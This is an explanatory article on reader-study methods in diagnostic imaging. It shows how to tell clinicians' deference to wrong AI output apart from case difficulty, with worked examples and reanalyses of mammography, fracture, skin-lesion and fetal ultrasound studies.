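# Separating deference from case difficulty when diagnostic AI is wrong in reader studies

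## Why low accuracy on AI-wrong cases has two possible causes

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians (the readers) interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the investigators know. The method is standard in radiology and suits any specialty that diagnoses from images or written case histories. To test diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) software, investigators have readers interpret the cases with the AI output in view (an aided reading) and usually also without it (an unaided reading). The difference in accuracy between the two is the average benefit of the software.

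Average accuracy can hide harm on cases where the AI is mistaken, so researchers often separate AI-wrong cases, where the output disagrees with the true diagnosis, from AI-right cases, where it agrees. Aided readers often do much worse on the AI-wrong cases. One possible cause is deference, meaning that seeing the AI output moved a reader's decision towards it, whether the reader adopted the answer or only searched the image less carefully. The other is that the cases were hard, and the same readers would have got many of them wrong without the AI. Accuracy alone does not show which cause was responsible. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) seem to have been the first in this literature to state the problem clearly, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. After a first experiment, they could not say whether computer-aided detection (CAD), the diagnostic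 software of the time, had misled their readers or the cancers were simply difficult. They then had other readers interpret the same cases without CAD, and concluded that both factors had contributed.

### How a reader study measures accuracy

A reader makes a false negative error by calling a diseased case normal, and a false positive error by reporting disease in a normal case. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader correctly calls positive, and specificity is the share of normal cases correctly called negative. These terms also apply to the AI on its own. Investigators score both the reader and the AI against a reference standard, such as a biopsy, the patient's later course, or the majority vote of experts who did not see the AI output.

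In the usual design, the multiple-reader multiple-case study, several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, describes unaided reading as generally the most relevant comparator, so it serves as the control arm. The FDA also recommends at least four weeks between sessions when a reader sees a case twice, so that memory of the first reading does not affect the second. Manufacturers may add extra diseased cases, or cases that clinicians find challenging, but the guidance advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them. A study that follows this advice includes only as many AI-wrong cases as happen to occur, which is a small number if the software is accurate.

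### Why software and clinicians fail on the same cases

Two readers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, trace this idea to software engineering. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that even differently designed systems fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Amoei and colleagues expect ambiguous and atypical patients to be the harder inputs in medicine. A clinician may err because of fatigue or a recently encountered diagnosis, and a language model because of the order of facts in its prompt, yet both may be wrong about the same patient.

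When an image is hard for both the reader and the AI, the cause is often physical. A fracture that has not displaced the bone leaves only a faint line, and a patient who moves during the scan blurs the image for every viewer. Dense breast tissue can hide a cancer or look like one, which is a problem for both radiologists and AI models, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

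A study of neck fractures gives an idea of how much AI errors overlap with cases that are hard for radiologists. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran fracture-detection software on CT scans from 328 patients. Two radiologists labelled every scan without seeing the AI output or each other's labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 25 scans on which the first two disagreed (40%) and on 19 of the other 303 (6%). All 15 fractures it missed were subtle: nine had no displacement and six had very little. In three of the 15, severe streak and motion artifacts lay across the fracture site. The AI's false alarms came mostly from degenerative changes, older fractures and image artifacts.

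The same counts give a rough estimate of the radiologists' accuracy. Exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement, so together they were right in 82.8% of their readings of the 29 AI-wrong scans and 97.5% of their readings of the 299 AI-right scans. Their accuracy was nearly 15 points lower on the AI-wrong scans even though they had seen no AI output. The estimate is imperfect because the radiologists' own labels supplied the reference standard, so any mistake that both of them made counts as a correct answer.

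In breast screening, the overlap between the cases radiologists miss and the cases AI misses looks smaller. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, reviewed 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every examination. About a quarter had been visible on an earlier mammogram that both radiologists passed as normal. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the true screen-detected ones. Both models were also less sensitive to cancers whose location experts had trouble agreeing on.

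AI systems also fail on cases that people find easy. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the software missed subtle and poorly imaged fractures, but it also misclassified normal growth plates as fractures, sometimes with high confidence. Its errors only partly overlapped with the readers' errors. A realistic model would therefore assume that AI errors are concentrated in hard cases but also occur in easier ones.

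### A gap of 21 points with no deference

An invented example shows how large an effect such a concentration can have. A case's difficulty here is the probability that a randomly chosen reader gets it wrong when working unaided. Suppose a study has 100 cases, 80 easy ones with a difficulty of 10% and 20 hard ones with a difficulty of 50%. The AI output is on screen throughout, but every reader ignores it.

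| Cases | Number | Reader accuracy | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 90% | 4 | 76 |
| Hard | 20 | 50% | 8 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 82% | 12 | 88 |

On average, a reader gets 4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5 = 7.6 of the 12 AI-wrong cases right, an accuracy of 63%. The same reader gets 76 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.5 = 74.4 of the 88 AI-right cases right, an accuracy of 85%. Accuracy is 21 points lower when the AI is wrong, even though the AI has had no influence on the readers. The entire gap arises because hard cases make up two thirds of the AI-wrong group and only 14% of the AI-right group.

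When the only possible answers are yes and no, a reader who is wrong on an AI-wrong case necessarily gives the same answer as the AI. An analyst could therefore truthfully report that the readers in this study agreed with wrong output in 37% of readings. But writing that they "followed" the wrong output would falsely claim that the AI caused those answers.

Unaided accuracy on AI-right cases minus unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases is the difficulty gap. Its size depends on how closely AI errors track difficulty. If *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, then

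difficulty gap = covariance of case difficulty and AI error ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

where AI error is 1 for an AI-wrong case and 0 for an AI-right one. In the example the covariance is 0.0224 and *p* is 0.12, which gives 0.0224 ÷ 0.1056, or 21 points again. The gap disappears if the AI errs at the same rate on easy and hard cases. It turns negative if the AI errs mainly on cases that people find easy, and then a comparison of AI-wrong with AI-right cases can make the harm look smaller than it is.

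A modest overlap between the model's errors and clinicians' errors is enough to produce a sizeable difficulty gap. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which the model is wrong on 75. Unaided clinicians are wrong on 15 of those 75 and on 80 of the other 925. They are therefore right on 80% of AI-wrong cases and 91% of AI-right cases, a gap of 11 points, even though the model and the clinicians are both more than 90% accurate overall.

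### The parts of the aided gap

Real readers do look at the output, so a real study mixes the difficulty gap with the effects of the AI. The mixture has a simple form. Write A for aided accuracy and U for unaided accuracy, with the type of case in brackets. The gap that aided readers show is A(right) − A(wrong), and adding and subtracting the unaided figures gives

A(right) − A(wrong) = [U(right) − U(wrong)] + [A(right) − U(right)] − [A(wrong) − U(wrong)]

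The aided gap equals the difficulty gap, plus the effect of AI output on accuracy in AI-right cases, minus its effect on accuracy in AI-wrong cases. When wrong output lowers accuracy, its effect is negative, so subtracting it widens the gap. This identity holds for any set of accuracies and requires no assumptions about how readers think.

Suppose the readers in the invented study now use the AI. Their accuracy rises from 85% to 90% on AI-right cases and falls from 63% to 50% on AI-wrong cases. The aided gap is 40 points, which consists of 21 points of difficulty, 5 points of benefit on the AI-right cases and 13 points of damage on the AI-wrong cases (the parts sum to 39 because of rounding). Someone who saw only the aided readings and attributed all 40 points to damage from the AI would overstate that damage threefold.

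An AI can widen the aided gap by helping readers when it is right as well as by misleading them when it is wrong. If aided accuracy were 95% on AI-right cases and 55% on AI-wrong cases, the gap would again be 40 points, but the AI would have lowered accuracy on AI-wrong cases by only 8 points. Aided readings alone cannot distinguish the two effects.

### Which comparison isolates the effect of wrong output

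The damage in the identity is the difference between aided and unaided accuracy on the same AI-wrong cases. Comparing readers within this subgroup is legitimate because it is selected by the AI's results, whereas selecting it by the readers' own results would be bad practice. Whether a real system errs on a given scan depends on the scan, the software version and the true diagnosis, all of which are settled before anyone sits down to read. The label "AI-wrong" is therefore like a patient's age in a drug trial, where comparing drug with placebo among patients over 70 is legitimate because the drug does not affect age. The AI-wrong cases are equally hard in both arms, so if the readers are the same or comparable, the difficulty cancels out of the subtraction.

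If aided readers are less accurate on AI-wrong cases than on AI-right cases, they may have deferred to the AI's errors, or the AI-wrong cases may have been harder to begin with. Comparing the two sets of cases cannot separate these causes, just as comparing patients over 70 with patients under 40 cannot show that a drug they all took caused the higher death rate among the older patients.

The argument requires the AI output to be independent of the reader. Image software that runs once on a stored scan meets this condition, but a conversational model may not. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases sampled from a randomized trial in which, when a language model answered after the clinician, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. When the model answers second, the clinician's mistake can cause the AI's mistake,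 so the "AI-wrong" label depends on the reader as well as the case. Investigators can prevent this by generating the output beforehand and showing every aided reader the same text.

### Rates of "following" in a fetal ultrasound study

Researchers still publish the uncorrected measure. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonio Suspect, a program that checks still ultrasound images for eight abnormal findings in the fetal brain, chest and abdomen. Thirteen US physicians read 750 images, 250 of them abnormal, once without the AI and once with it, at least 28 days apart. With the AI, average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. The paired design supports these large gains well.

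The problem arises in an exploratory analysis of the AI's errors. The AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, which would be about 90 images. Readers followed its false negatives in 70% of readings and its false positives in 76%.

Some of the printed percentages do not add up. The results section divides the AI errors into 26% false negatives and 64% false positives, which leaves 10% unexplained. Those might be images for which the program returned "Can't be Analyzed", a response available for two of the eight findings, or 64% might be a misprint for 74%. The program's accuracy on its own fits the misprint somewhat better. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) lists a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on a larger set of 8,745 images. On 250 abnormal and 500 normal images, those rates would produce about 17 false negatives and 46 false positives, a split of 27%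 to 73%. This check is loose because the rates yield errors on only 8% of images instead of 12%. For the false positives, the results section reports that readers followed the AI in 76% of readings and did not follow it in 30%, a total of 106%. The discussion gives the second figure once as 23% and once as 24%. Only 24% is consistent with 76%, so the 30% is probably a slip, perhaps carried over from the false negatives, where the figures are 70% and 30%.

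These percentages are aided error rates on AI-wrong images. Morisset and colleagues say that physicians "corrected" the AI in the remaining cases, roughly a quarter to a third of its errors, which to them suggests synergy between human and machine. But the readers in the invented example would score 63% on the same measure without looking at the AI. A physician who gives the right answer on an AI-wrong image may have overruled the AI or may have found the image easy.

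The study's overall averages give a rough idea of how much deference could have contributed. Unaided, the physicians missed 46% of abnormal findings across the whole set. Their miss rate on the AI's false negatives was higher, at 70%, but those images were probably harder than average, and a moderate difference in difficulty could account for much of the excess. Unaided physicians raised false alarms on 19% of normal images, and difficulty alone would have to quadruple that rate to reach the 76% seen on the AI's false positives. Deference is therefore the more plausible contributor to those false alarms, although averages over all images cannot show how much it contributed.

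The physicians' unaided readings could separate deference from case difficulty. All thirteen read every AI-wrong image without the software, so subtracting their aided accuracy on those images from their unaided accuracy would give the effect of wrong output without new data. The paper does not report unaided accuracy on those images.

The habit extends to summaries of other people's work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, says radiologists' accuracy "fell" when AI suggestions were wrong, although the two percentages it compares come from different mammograms. Amoei and colleagues know of no current reporting standard for clinical AI that requires investigators to report how often humans and AI err on the same cases.

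## Skin images that defeat both AI and dermatologists

Showing clinicians the cases an AI got wrong, without showing them its output, is one way to test whether those cases are hard. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) did this with dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They asked six dermatologists to diagnose images that a whole set of neural networks had misclassified, along with images that the networks had all classified correctly. The dermatologists were right far less often on the misclassified images. Cino and colleagues used this result to question a randomized trial in which trainee doctors had lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

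### 823 images that every model misclassified

The images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 dermatoscopic images in eight diagnostic classes, including melanoma, ordinary moles (nevi) and basal cell carcinoma. Cino and colleagues used five versions of the convolutional neural network, a long-established design for image recognition. They divided the collection into five parts and trained each version five times, leaving out a different part each time, which produced 25 networks. Each image was therefore in the training data of 20 networks and new to the other five, one of each version.

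All the models misclassified the same 823 images. To test whether chance could explain this, Cino and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across the images, keeping its total number of errors the same, and counted the images that every model got wrong. They repeated this 100,000 times to estimate how many shared errors to expect if no image were harder than any other. The count was usually between 0 and 3 and never came close to 823.

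The range of 0 to 3 also suggests that "all models" in this test means five sets of answers, one per version. If five models are each wrong on 13% of images and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on 0.13⁵ of the images, or about one in the whole collection. With 25 independent models, the expected number would be practically zero. The five sets were presumably the networks' answers on images they had not seen in training.

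The test rules out coincidence but does not identify the cause. Networks with similar designs and the same training images may share weaknesses that people do not have. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors were more like one another than like the physicians'. Rare diagnoses could also contribute, since networks have fewer examples to learn from, but they cannot explain most of the 823. Even if each network were wrong on 40% of every class, independent errors would coincide on only about 1% of images, or roughly 250. The networks must have had trouble with the same individual images, and finding out whether people would too requires testing human readers.

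### How the dermatologists did

The six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, independently diagnosed 190 of the "difficult" images and 80 controls on a website that showed the image and some patient details. Cino and colleagues had drawn the controls at random from the images that all the models classified correctly. The dermatologists could choose "Other" if they were unsure.

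Cino and colleagues took the majority diagnosis for each image. Because six votes can tie, the most experienced dermatologist assessed the images again to provide a seventh vote. The researchers excluded "Other" responses and images without a majority, which left 152 difficult images and 74 controls. The majority diagnosis was correct for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the controls.

| True diagnosis | Difficult images: majority right | Controls: majority right |
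|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 31 of 58 | 9 of 10 |
| Nevus | 7 of 26 | 7 of 10 |
| Benign keratosis | 1 of 22 | 5 of 10 |
| Actinic keratosis | 2 of 16 | 3 of 10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0 of 14 | 5 of 8 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Vascular lesion | 2 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| All | 45 of 152 | 49 of 74 |

Some right answers are lucky, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two sets of labels, here the majority diagnoses and the true ones:

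kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the dermatologists had given each diagnosis as often as they did, but to randomly chosen images. It was 23% for the difficult images, largely because melanoma was both the most common true diagnosis (58 images) and the most common answer (64). Kappa was therefore (0.296 − 0.231) ÷ 0.769, or 0.08, barely better than chance. For the controls, chance agreement was 13% and kappa was 0.61.

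Fleiss' kappa measures how much several readers agree with one another, regardless of the true diagnosis. The calculation averages the share of reader pairs that agree on each image, then makes a similar correction for chance. Kappa was 0.275 for the difficult images and 0.456 for the controls.

This second measure helps show whether the images were hard or merely mislabeled. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another as much on the difficult images as on the controls. They agreed less, so at least some of the images were hard in themselves. But their agreement with one another fell much less than their agreement with the labels. On many difficult images, several dermatologists apparently gave the same diagnosis, which differed from the label. This could happen because the lesion closely resembles another disease or because the label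 is wrong.

### Could something other than difficulty explain the gap?

Label errors are a particular worry because Cino and colleagues selected images that all five networks got wrong. A network that correctly recognizes a mislabelled lesion counts as wrong, so these images will include a disproportionate number of mislabelled ones. If 1% of the labels in the collection were wrong, about 250 images, and all five networks recognized the real disease in half of them, about 125 of the 823 shared errors would be label errors. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 images, and microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those. For the other 569, they relied on the high rates of tissue confirmation reported for the remaining source collections.

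The mix of diagnoses does not explain the gap. Melanomas made up 38% of the difficult images and 14% of the controls, and the dermatologists were comparatively good at recognizing melanoma, so the mix favoured the difficult group. With the same mix, accuracy on the controls would have been about 70% and the gap 40 points instead of 37. This adjustment is imprecise because it uses only eight to ten controls per diagnosis.

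Cino and colleagues dropped a larger share of the difficult images (38 of 190, or 20%) than of the controls (6 of 80, or 8%). Counting every dropped image as a failure would lower the dermatologists' accuracy to 24% on the difficult images and 61% on the controls, leaving the gap almost unchanged. The gap would be smallest, at 18 points, if the dermatologists had been right on all 38 dropped difficult images and wrong on all six dropped controls.

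Image quality probably contributed less to the failures than the abstract suggests by calling it "a primary driver". The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the difficult group. Even if all 18 were in that group, they would be less than a tenth of it. Cino and colleagues also say they excluded low-quality images from the analysis. If so, the 37-point gap must have other causes. Blur also makes a case difficult, although a dermatologist in a clinic could take another photograph or examine the patient.

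### Why the gap would be smaller for one AI system and one reader

The study is good evidence of a difficulty gap, but 37 points is too high an estimate for an ordinary reader study because Cino and colleagues compared images that every model missed with images that every model got right. A reader study usually tests one system, whose errors include many images that other systems would classify correctly. If a typical network is wrong on 13% to 20% of the 25,000 images, it makes 3,250 to 5,000 errors, and the 823 images that every model missed are only a sixth to a quarter of them.

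The dermatologists did not see the remaining errors, so the difficulty of those images is unknown. If the dermatologists' accuracy on them were 48%, midway between the two groups, they would be right on about 44% of one network's errors. The difficulty gap would then be a little over 20 points, closer to the 15 points estimated from the radiologists' labels for the neck-fracture scans.

Majority voting can exaggerate the gap further. Suppose seven readers answer a yes-or-no question and err independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time. A 20-point difference in individual accuracy becomes a 42-point difference in majority accuracy. The exaggeration in this study is hard to calculate because the dermatologists chose among eight diagnoses and presumably made some of the same mistakes.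 The accuracy of individual dermatologists would be a better measure of case difficulty.

The networks are also dated. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians and several AI systems on standardized skin cases. Dermatology Times reported accuracies of 56.7% for a convolutional network, 72.2% for a newer model and 74.2% for expert dermatologists. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, possibly on different kinds of lesion, so its difficulty gap could be larger or smaller.

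### What the 12.2% drop in a randomized trial was measured against

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at a hospital in Seoul in which eight trainee doctors examined 576 patients with suspected skin cancer. The trainees had AI assistance for 295 randomly chosen patients, and their first-choice diagnosis was right for 53.9% of these patients, compared with 43.8% of the 281 examined without it. But when the algorithm's top three suggestions were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2%. Cino and colleagues object that the AI may not have caused this drop, because images that an AI gets wrong are harder for doctors too.

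The objection depends on the baseline, which the trial's abstract does not specify. There are three plausible candidates:

- **Other aided patients.** If Han and colleagues compared AI-wrong with AI-right patients, the drop mixes difficulty with the effects of the AI, and the objection is sound.
- **Comparable unaided patients.** They could have run the algorithm on the unaided group's photographs afterwards and picked out the patients it got wrong. Randomization would have made these patients about as difficult as the AI-wrong patients in the aided group, so the objection would lose most of its force.
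- **The same patients before the AI output appeared.** Here the difficulty is identical by definition, and the objection fails.

The last is the most likely. Kim (2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the trial's investigators titled *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, describes the procedure. In the aided group, the trainee examined the patient and recorded a diagnosis, then uploaded photographs, saw the algorithm's suggestions and recorded a diagnosis again. Kim compares accuracy before and after assistance throughout, and reports the algorithm's own accuracy only for the aided group. Its top three suggestions included the right disease for 72.9% of those patients, so all three were wrong for about 80.

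The trainees' overall accuracy is also evidence against reading the 12.2-point difference as a comparison with other aided patients. In Kim's figures, which differ slightly from the published ones, overall accuracy was 40.0% before assistance and 52.5% afterwards. If aided accuracy had been only 12.2 points lower for AI-wrong patients than for the rest, it would have been about 44% for the AI-wrong patients. It is hard to believe that the trainees did better with three wrong suggestions than they had across all patients without any, especially if the AI-wrong patients were harder than average.

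If the 12.2% figure is a before-and-after drop in percentage points, the trainees would have lost a net of about ten correct diagnoses among the 80 patients the AI misdiagnosed. The aided group gained 37 correct diagnoses overall, so the trainees would have gained about 47 among the other 215 patients, or 22 points. The thesis does not report the 12.2% figure, so this reading is an inference.

People may change their minds on a second look even without AI, which weakens before-and-after comparisons. Kim tested this in an earlier study at two hospitals, where a control group of trainees reviewed their photographs again. Their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%, though the rise could have been due to chance. Since a second look did not seem to lower accuracy, it is an unlikely explanation for the drop in the later trial, although Kim did not separately analyze patients whom the AI would have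 misdiagnosed.

### AI errors that are easy for people

AI can also fail for reasons unrelated to how hard a case is for a person. The patients in the Seoul trial had 83 conditions, and the algorithm had not been trained on 30 of them. It could not name those 30 even when they looked typical, but a doctor who knew the disease might recognize it at once.

A similar problem arose with fracture software in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile and often makes them look unusual. The software's developers had not trained it specifically on such bones. For *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists marked fractures on 336 X-ray images, first without the software and then, eight weeks later, with it. In the unaided round, at least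 five of the seven disagreed with the software on 86 findings, and they were right on 76 of these (88%).

That percentage is not the radiologists' accuracy on AI-wrong cases, because it counts only disagreements and so leaves out mistakes that the radiologists and the software both made. The software made 142 errors (80 missed fractures and 62 false alarms), and 76 is only 54% of 142. Even this figure is approximate, because Pauling and colleagues matched false alarms without requiring them to be in the same place.

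The fractures that the software missed allow a better estimate of the difficulty gap. All seven radiologists found 16 of these 80 fractures, six found another 20, and five found another 16, for a total of 312 detections out of a possible 560. At most four radiologists found each of the other 28, adding at most 112 detections. The radiologists' unaided sensitivity was therefore between 56% and 76% for the fractures that the software missed. Given their overall sensitivity of 79.9%, it must have been between 83% and 95% for the fractures that the software found. The difficulty gap was therefore at least 7 points even in this study, where most of the radiologists found most of the fractures that the software missed.

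The same study contains evidence of deference. Pauling and colleagues counted how often the radiologists changed their minds between rounds. On the 80 fractures that the software missed, the average radiologist withdrew 16.3 correct marks in the aided round and added 6.7, a net loss of 9.6 marks, or 12 points of sensitivity. The same radiologists read the same fractures in both rounds, so difficulty cannot explain the loss. The radiologists may have become more cautious about marking fractures by the second round, since their false alarms also fell by more than a third. But general caution should also have lowered their sensitivity to the 126 fractures that the software found, and that rose by 3 points.

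In mammography, the overlap between AI and human errors is moderate. Cancers that both screening radiologists had overlooked made up about a quarter of those Jiang and colleagues studied but, based on the reported sensitivities, about 35% of those the better of the two AI models missed. That model's sensitivity was 95.5% where experts agreed almost perfectly on a cancer's location and still 90.8% where they agreed least. Older CAD software also had more trouble with cancers that readers found hard.

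### Do radiologists overturn AI errors more readily than human ones?

Differences between AI errors and human errors can also distort studies of how much people trust AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They saw marks from a first reader, either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones. The study randomized who the first reader was and whether the second reader knew this.

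The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reader was the AI rather than a human, holding constant whether the first reading was correct. Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI opinion as a wrong human one. That overstates the result, because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. For example, an odds ratio of 2.14 would raise a 40% chance of correction to 59%, about one and a half times as high.

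The AI and the human first readers also made different errors. The difference in correction rates came mainly from the AI's false alarms, many of which were marks on benign calcium deposits. Second readers corrected 63% of the false alarms on large deposits and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist reading first would probably have dismissed an obviously benign deposit, so the human false alarms were likely to be more convincing. Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for breast density but not for how hard each finding was to judge. Second readers may therefore have overturned more AI errors because they distrusted the AI, because its errors were easier to spot, or both.

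Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Sossavi and colleagues assigned this knowledge at random, so differences between the cases are an unlikely explanation. The same random assignment could help to show why AI errors had higher odds of correction than human errors. If distrust of AI was the reason, the AI-human difference in odds should shrink when second readers did not know where the marks came from, whereas it should persist if the AI's errors were simply easier to spot. The published models do not estimate this difference separately for the two conditions.

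## British mammography experiments that added readers without the computer

Cino and colleagues could measure difficulty but not deference, because no reader saw the AI's answer while reading their images. Alberdi and colleagues tested both conditions in two mammography experiments, with CAD marks in Study 1 and without them in Study 2.

### Study 1: twenty readers with CAD

The researchers worked in software reliability and psychology, and they treated the reader and the software as two components of one system. To predict how often such a system fails, they needed to know how likely a reader is to miss a cancer that CAD has missed. An earlier UK trial of 50 readers could not give a good estimate, because CAD had missed only about 16 of its 60 cancers. They designed Study 1 to get a better one. Because they wanted to measure errors with CAD in use, they planned no unaided readings.

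The manufacturer of the R2 ImageChecker software supplied 60 cases from a collection it had used to train the algorithm. Thirty were cancers. CAD had marked 10 of these correctly, marked only the wrong areas on 11, and left 9 unmarked. It had missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with 27% to 35% in the case sets of the earlier trial. So that readers would not notice the change, Alberdi and colleagues kept the set at 60 cases, included almost as many correctly marked cancers as before (10 instead of 11 to 13), and exceeded the highest number of cancers in any earlier set by only five.

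The readers were twelve radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read mammograms, and one breast clinician, a doctor who specializes in breast disease but is not a radiologist. All twenty had taken part in the trial and knew the software. For each case they examined the films as usual, looked at a printout showing the CAD marks, and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The twenty readers recalled 52% of the cancers on average, with individual scores ranging from 27% to 70%. Readers using CAD in the earlier trial had recalled 76%, and readers in everyday practice recall about 80%. The twenty readers recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers but 21% of the unmarked ones, and all of them missed the same two unmarked cancers.

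Alberdi and colleagues could not interpret this result without unaided readings. There was a serious possibility that the cases were difficult because of their source, since a cancer that software misses in its developer's own training collection is probably faint or unusual.

### Study 2: nineteen readers without CAD

Nineteen other readers (six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians) then interpreted the same 60 cases without CAD. They did not know which cancers CAD had marked, but Alberdi and colleagues sorted their decisions by the CAD output, which gave an unaided baseline for each group of cancers. Average sensitivity was 68% (range 50% to 87%), significantly better than in Study 1 but still below normal practice.

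| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |

The identity given earlier splits the aided gap between correctly marked and unmarked cancers into its parts:

81 − 21 = (90 − 46) + (81 − 90) − (21 − 46)

60 = 44 − 9 + 25

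Of the 60-point gap, 44 points were also present among readers who had never seen the marks, so case difficulty explains most of the gap. But readers with CAD scored 25 points lower than those without it on the same nine unmarked cancers, which difficulty cannot explain. For all 20 cancers that CAD missed, marked or not, recall was about 39% with CAD and 57% without it, so the measured effect of wrong output was a loss of 18 points.

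*Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), a conference abstract on the same experiment, gives 46% and 88% for the unmarked cancers. This is probably a copying error, because 46% is the unaided readers' score on unmarked cancers and 88% is their score on unmarked normal cases.

One possible reason a blank printout does more damage than one with marks in the wrong places is that it stands out. The software put false marks on most mammograms, about two per case in one evaluation. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) describe sessions in which observers listened to readers thinking aloud. Some readers took the absence of a mark as evidence that a woman did not need recalling, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention to suspicious areas. The researchers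 thought it plausible that readers also searched unmarked films less carefully, but found no evidence of this in the trial or in Studies 1 and 2. Either behaviour would count as deference, and the two cannot be distinguished from the recall decision alone.

The scoring may also have missed some errors caused by misplaced marks, because a recall counted as correct whenever the woman had cancer, even if the reader was worried about a harmless area that CAD had marked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms from the earlier trial and found that about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers were based on something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it, so the marks did not increase them overall in that trial. They may still have done so in Study 1, where more than a third of the cancers had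 marks only in the wrong places.

### What the 9-point deficit may mean

The readers with CAD also did worse than the unaided readers on the ten cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where they should have done at least as well. This deficit affects how much of the 25-point loss one can attribute to the missing marks.

The difference was not statistically significant (F = 2.09) and may be due to chance. When a test compares two groups, F is the square of the ratio of the difference to its standard error, so the standard error here was about 6 points. The true deficit could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 21 points.

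Another possibility is that CAD did harm even when it was right. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter, suggest that a reader may dismiss a correct mark when several obviously false ones surround it, and that readers who know the marks are coming may be less inclined to recall a doubtful case on their first look. The second effect would lower recall of every kind of cancer, whatever CAD then showed. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that neither process requires the reader to trust the software. If CAD caused the deficit in one of these ways, it also caused the whole 25-point loss on unmarked cancers, and there is no reason to subtract anything from that loss.

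The remaining explanation is that the Study 1 readers would have recalled fewer cancers than the Study 2 readers even without CAD. If so, the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers measures that underlying difference, and subtracting it from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves a loss of 16 points specific to unmarked cancers (a difference in differences).

The subtraction assumes that correct marks neither helped nor hurt. If they raised recall by 3 points, the Study 1 readers were 12 points weaker, and the specific loss was only 13. The subtraction also assumes that weaker readers lose the same number of points on easy and hard cancers. That is doubtful, because unaided recall of the correctly marked cancers was 90%, which left readers less room to differ than on the unmarked ones, where recall was in the middle of the scale.

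Using odds instead of percentage points changes the answer considerably. For the correctly marked cancers, the odds of recall were 9 to 1 without CAD and about 4.3 to 1, a little under half, for the Study 1 readers, who had CAD. Reducing the odds by the same factor for the unmarked cancers would lower recall from 46% to 29%. Observed recall was 21%, so the loss specific to unmarked cancers was only 8 points.

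Alberdi and colleagues did not test whether the loss on unmarked cancers was larger than the loss on correctly marked ones. A rough calculation from their F statistics, treating the two losses as independent, puts the 16-point excess at about twice its standard error, which is borderline statistical significance. The calculation also does not allow for the small number of unmarked cancers. There were only nine, and one of them accounted for about two fifths of all correct decisions on these cancers because sixteen of the twenty readers recalled it.

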